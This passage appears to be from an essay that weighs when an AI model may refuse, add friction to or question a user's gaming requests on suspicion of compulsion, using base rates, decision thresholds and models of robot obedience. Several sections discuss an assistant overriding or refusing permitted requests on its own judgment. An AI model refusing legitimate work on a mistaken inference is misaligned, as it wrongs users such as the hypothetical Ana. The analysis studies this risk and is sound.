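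Even if the classifier found every compulsion, its predictive value would rise only to 29%. At its original sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 98.2% to reach a predictive value of 50%. To reach 90%, it would need about 99.8%, which means wrongly flagging no more than 200 of the 98,000 users without a compulsion. If the company ran the original classifier on all its users, including people who hardly play, the base rate might be 0.2%, and the predictive value would then be about 3.5%.

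Maraz and colleagues note that a test for a rare condition is better at ruling it out than at confirming it. Only about 0.2% of the users whom this classifier doesn't flag have a compulsion, but even without a test, the assistant could already have been 98% sure that any one of them didn't have one.

An assistant that people use every day also has many chances to be wrong. If it checks each user once a month and its errors are independent, the share of users without a compulsion whom it flags at least once in a year is

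1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

or about 45,000 people. In reality, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because Ana's long sessions and odd requests will look much the same in March as in February. In the extreme case, the classifier flags the same 4,900 people every month. It makes 58,800 false flags over the year either way, but now each of these people gets twelve of them.

The company might try to solve the problem by waiting for three flags in a row. If the errors were independent, this would work extremely well. Over three months, only about 12 users without a compulsion would get three flags, compared with 1,458 users who have one. If the errors were perfectly correlated, all 4,900 wrongly flagged users would get three flags. Repeating a test helps only if its mistakes are partly due to chance, and mistakes about people with unusual preferences are mostly not.

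### How sure the assistant needs to be

A predictive value of 27% may be enough for some actions and far too low for others. Let p be the probability that a user has a compulsion, B the benefit of intervening if they do, and C the cost of intervening if they don't, both compared with doing nothing. On average, intervening does more good than harm if

pB > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C)

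The assistant should be more than 50% sure before intervening if a mistaken intervention does as much harm as a correct one does good, and more than 90% sure if it does nine times as much harm.

The table applies the rule to four things an assistant might do about heavy gaming. Friction means a small obstacle that stays in place unless the user turns it off, such as a ten-minute wait before the assistant helps with the game. The benefits and harms are invented.

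| Intervention | B | C | Minimum probability | Highest acceptable false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a question | 10 | 1 | 9% | 18.4% |
| Offering an optional limit | 12 | 3 | 20% | 7.3% |
| Adding friction by default | 15 | 10 | 40% | 2.8% |
| Refusing to help | 10 | 40 | 80% | 0.5% |

The last column assumes the same base rate and sensitivity as before, and comes from

highest acceptable false-positive rate = sensitivity × b / (1 − b) × B / C

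The tolerable error rate therefore depends on the intervention. The classifier in the example has a false-positive rate of 5%, which is low enough for asking a question or offering a limit, but too high for adding friction and about ten times too high for refusing. Clinical researchers also adjust their standards to the purpose. *The Clinical Utility of the Chen Internet Addiction Scale—Gaming Version* gives one questionnaire separate cut-offs for screening, diagnosis and estimating prevalence.

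An intervention that passes the minimum is better than doing nothing, but another may be better still. With these numbers, asking a question is best up to a 50% probability of compulsion, offering a limit is best from 50% to 70%, and adding friction is best above that. Refusing is never best, even for a user who certainly has a compulsion, because friction would help that user more. The table gives refusing a low benefit because *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) says that overly restrictive responses lead people to disengage or find a way around them. Ben, for example, could ask another chatbot for his gaming schedule. If refusals worked three times as well as the table assumes, refusing would be best above about 67%.

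The harm from an error also depends on how the assistant responds. Sharma and colleagues list questions that return users to their own values, such as "What matters most to you here?" Ana could answer this in a sentence and get on with her schedule. Ben might say that his exam matters most and then play all night, so the assistant would also need to ask what happened the last time he tried to stop. In the Instagram experiment, prompting people to think about addiction made them feel less in control, so a clumsier question could do more harm. If that raised the harm of a wrong question from 1 to 5, the minimum probability for asking would be 33%, and the assistant shouldn't ask the users it had flagged.

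An assistant could also give a warning. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) considers systems that manage people's brain data and have a duty to act in their interests. It recommends that these systems warn people or suggest a less invasive option instead of blocking a request, and go ahead if the person shows genuine understanding. This is sensible when someone may be missing information, but it wouldn't help much with a compulsion. Ben already understands how the game is affecting his exams, so he would pass the test of understanding, and Ana would have to take it unnecessarily.

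*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) also favors assistants with a duty to serve their users' interests, but as advisers rather than moral authorities. If a user asks for tips on the best vape, for example, the assistant could provide information about vaping even though vaping may harm the user. It would refuse only egregious requests, such as illegal or highly unethical ones. By that standard, it would never refuse to write a gaming schedule, even if it were sure the user had a compulsion.

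### Why a wrong refusal costs so much

Some people might think that a cost of 40 for a wrong refusal is exaggerated, since Ana could write her own schedule. But she would also have an assistant that acted on a false belief about what she wanted. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, explain what is wrong with this by way of a case in which interference is acceptable. Two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that she steps onto a downtown train, and the other pulls her off. London and Heidari think that this kind of paternalism is justified under four conditions:

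1. the friend knows what she would choose, given her own goals and values, if she were well informed and had thought about it;
2. she is unaware of a fact that would change her choice;
3. the friend can't tell her in time for her to choose for herself;
4. the interference does not burden her more than the mistake would put her at risk.

Paternalism that fails any of these conditions is unjustified, and they regard it as a moral wrong in its own right. On this view, a refusal could wrong Ana even if she enjoyed her free evening. She already knows everything relevant, and if she didn't, the assistant could tell her. An assistant will rarely meet the third condition during a conversation, because it can nearly always give the user the missing information.

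Ben doesn't meet the conditions either, because they concern ignorance, and he knows all the relevant facts but still can't stop. London and Heidari do accept a restriction that would suit him better. Someone who tends to send regrettable messages when drunk might install software that blocks messages until they solve some math problems, even if they know all the relevant facts when drunk. London and Heidari consider such software permissible mainly because the person sets it up in advance, against a specific behavior they can foresee, and because it restricts them only briefly and in one respect.

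They also expect mistakes about other people's values to be common, because anyone who acts on someone else's behalf is likely to misjudge how reliable their guesses are. This is a serious problem for the threshold rule. Suppose an assistant refuses whenever it estimates the probability of a compulsion to be above 80%, but only 60% of those users have one. Given the figures in the table, its refusals would do more harm than good, even if it followed the rule every time.

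### People who ask for help

Suppose some users ask the assistant to watch for signs that they are losing control of their gaming, and to stop helping with the game if it sees any. People who make this request are much more likely than other players to have a compulsion. If half of them do, the classifier's predictive value is 95% in this group, compared with 27% among heavy players.

A mistake also harms them less, because they chose the arrangement and can end it. If consent reduces the harm of a wrong refusal from 40 to 5, the minimum probability needed to justify refusing falls from 80% to 33%. It could then be reasonable to refuse almost everyone the classifier flags in this group, even though the same refusals would be indefensible for players in general.

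The assumption that half of them have a compulsion is plausible for people who seek treatment. Of the 218 treatment seekers in the study by Wölfling and colleagues, 74 did not meet the criteria for internet addiction. If all the others did, the base rate was 66%, and the German questionnaire would have a predictive value of about 90% at the clinic, given the same sensitivity and specificity that produced 8.9% for the general population. But asking an assistant for help takes much less effort than going to a clinic, so the base rate among its users could be lower.

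The 95% also depends on the classifier being as accurate with people who ask for help as with everyone else. That is doubtful, because someone who worries about their gaming without having a compulsion probably resembles Ben more than Ana does. If half the people had a compulsion and the classifier were as accurate as the German questionnaire was at the clinic, the predictive value would be 82%. *Three Diagnoses for Problematic Hypersexuality; Which Criteria Predict Help-Seeking Behavior?* argues that people unsure whether they are addicted to sex need their own cut-offs, because misdiagnosis is most likely and most harmful for them. *Characteristics and treatment response of self-identified problematic Internet users* describes a clinic whose patients had identified themselves as having a problem. The clinic still used a strict cut-off of 70 on a scale from 20 to 100, following advice to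 avoid false positives.

People can consent without making up their own minds. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) warns that a user under coercion may state a decision firmly, and that a user who has gradually handed their judgment to a system may be entirely satisfied. It recommends checking how the person reached the decision, including whether they had real alternatives and could have disagreed. A man might ask for a gaming block because his wife is standing behind him. But an assistant that doubted everyone's consent would have no reason to believe Ana when she said she was happy with her life. The warning is more useful for requests that give the assistant power over the user than for requests to be left alone.

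Users also need to be able to change their minds. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) examines whether people can revise an earlier direction to an assistant and keep authority over what it does. This is difficult for someone like Ben, because a block he could cancel at midnight would help him little, and one he could never cancel might outlast his reasons for it. He could choose a block that ends the morning after he cancels it.

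### When more false positives are worth accepting

Intervening only with consent would miss many people. In the Hungarian pornography survey, most people with four or more symptoms did not consider themselves addicted, and some of them probably had a real problem. Others know they have a problem but are too ashamed to ask for help, and a child may not know help exists.

Missing someone can also do far more harm than a false alarm. Stewart and Connors give the example of an airline pilot with a drinking problem, whom a screening test should be sensitive enough to catch. In the threshold rule, a serious harm makes B large. If B were 1,000 and C were still 40, the assistant should refuse whenever the probability of a compulsion is above 4%. It would then refuse all 6,700 users it flagged, although 4,900 of them had no compulsion.

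This argument is correct but incomplete, because B is the good that the intervention does, which can be much smaller than the harm but no larger. If a refusal prevented the harm in one case out of a hundred, B would be 10, and the assistant would again need to be 80% sure. An assistant can also refuse because of a serious danger, such as drunk driving, without deciding whether the user has a compulsion.

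We have little reason to assume that a refusal does much good. Stewart and Connors write that screening for a disorder makes sense only if an effective treatment exists and works better when started early. Wölfling and colleagues tested a treatment for internet addiction with 15 group sessions and eight individual ones, and the patients' symptoms fell considerably. But this was a pilot study of 42 men with no untreated comparison group, so some of them might have improved anyway. A chatbot that declines to write a schedule offers much less than this treatment, and can't be assumed to have the same effect.

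Doctors can accept many false positives because screening is only their first step. Stewart and Connors recommend following a positive test for risky drinking with a more thorough diagnostic evaluation, perhaps with brief advice in the meantime. Maraz and colleagues think that questionnaires for behavioral addictions should serve only as an early "gate", and that only a clinical interview can show that a particular person's behavior is pathological.

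They add that false positives do more harm with behavioral addictions than in medicine, because alarming media coverage can lead to moral panic and needless family conflict. They may underestimate the harm in medicine, where a false alarm about cancer can mean weeks of fear and a biopsy. But the biopsy usually settles the question, while a user whom an assistant wrongly suspects of a compulsion may never get a clear answer or even learn of the suspicion.

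An assistant could add a second stage by asking the people it flags about the last few times they meant to stop playing. Suppose that 70% of those with a compulsion describe repeated failures, and 10% of those without one do. That would leave 1,260 users who have a compulsion and 490 who don't, raising the predictive value from 27% to 72%, which would be enough for friction but still not for refusing. The second stage would also miss 540 people whom the classifier had correctly flagged. As with Ben's deletions and his wish to stop, the improvement would be smaller if the two signs weren't independent.

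### When inferring preferences beats obeying

An assistant that always obeyed would never wrongly override anyone, but it would also carry out every request that a user made by mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of this tradeoff, in which a person who knows what they want gives orders to a robot, meaning any autonomous system. The robot doesn't know what the person wants, but it can learn from the orders and decide each time whether to obey.

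The person sometimes gives the wrong order. If there are two options and one is better by an amount d, the chance that the person orders the better one is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/β))

where a higher β means more random choices. With d and β both equal to 2, the person gets it right 73% of the time. A robot that has learned from many orders which option the person prefers can choose it every time.

Milli and colleagues measured the robot's advantage as

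Δ = average reward from the robot's choices − average reward from obeying every order

A robot that has a correct model and makes the best use of what it has learned provably never has a negative advantage (Δ) over an obedient robot. Its advantage is zero only if it always does what an obedient robot would, which is the best policy only when the person never errs. The advantage is eventually larger with a more error-prone person, but the robot takes longer to learn what that person wants because their orders are less informative.

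The result depends on the robot having a correct model of what the person might care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues left some features that determined the person's rewards out of the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than if it had always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient, and it still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

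An assistant might misjudge Ana because its model of her is missing a feature. Suppose the model includes rest, money and amusement, but not the pride she takes in mastering something difficult. When she asks for a six o'clock alarm to practice the part of the game she most dislikes, nothing in the model explains the request, so the assistant treats it as an error. Its designers would do better to include too many possible reasons than too few.

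Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect the problem. It obeys every order for a trial period and checks how often it can find preferences that would make an order sensible. If it often can't, its model probably lacks something, and it should go on obeying. In their simulation, with a trial period of ten orders, a robot that used this check did better than one that didn't when features were missing from its model, and equally well when none were. The check could reduce repeated false positives among people with unusual preferences. If an assistant could make no sense of most of Ana's requests in her first month, it should first suspect that its model of her is wrong.

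The model is less helpful for Ben. It assumes that people's errors are random and so cancel out over time, but a compulsion repeatedly pushes him towards the same choice. If he asked for help to play on nine evenings out of ten, the robot would infer that he strongly preferred playing. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people's errors aren't random in this way, and mention the work by Evans and colleagues on temptation as a step towards a better model.

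The model also leaves out the harm London and Heidari emphasize. The robot's reward depends only on what it does, so disobeying someone is harmless if the result is good. If people also mind having their requests overruled, the robot should disobey only when it expects the benefit to outweigh that harm. In any case, Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable.

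Researchers are still working out what rate of error an assistant could be allowed. *When Robots Say No* (2025) presents a benchmark for ethical disobedience by robots. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist what a user says they want for their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. It leaves both questions open, but adds that someone must be accountable if such systems systematically disadvantage certain groups. People with unusual preferences could be one such group, because correlated errors would fall on the same users every month.

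*Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents a system that infers people's motives from their behavior. The paper acknowledges the risk of paternalism and notes that AI outputs often sound authoritative even when they rest on subjective judgments. The system proposes actions without consulting the user, but the paper suggests that users could edit the proposals or supply the first idea themselves. An assistant could let people correct its account of their motives in the same way. If Ana saw that it had attributed her early practice to a loss of control, she could delete that and write that she wanted to win.
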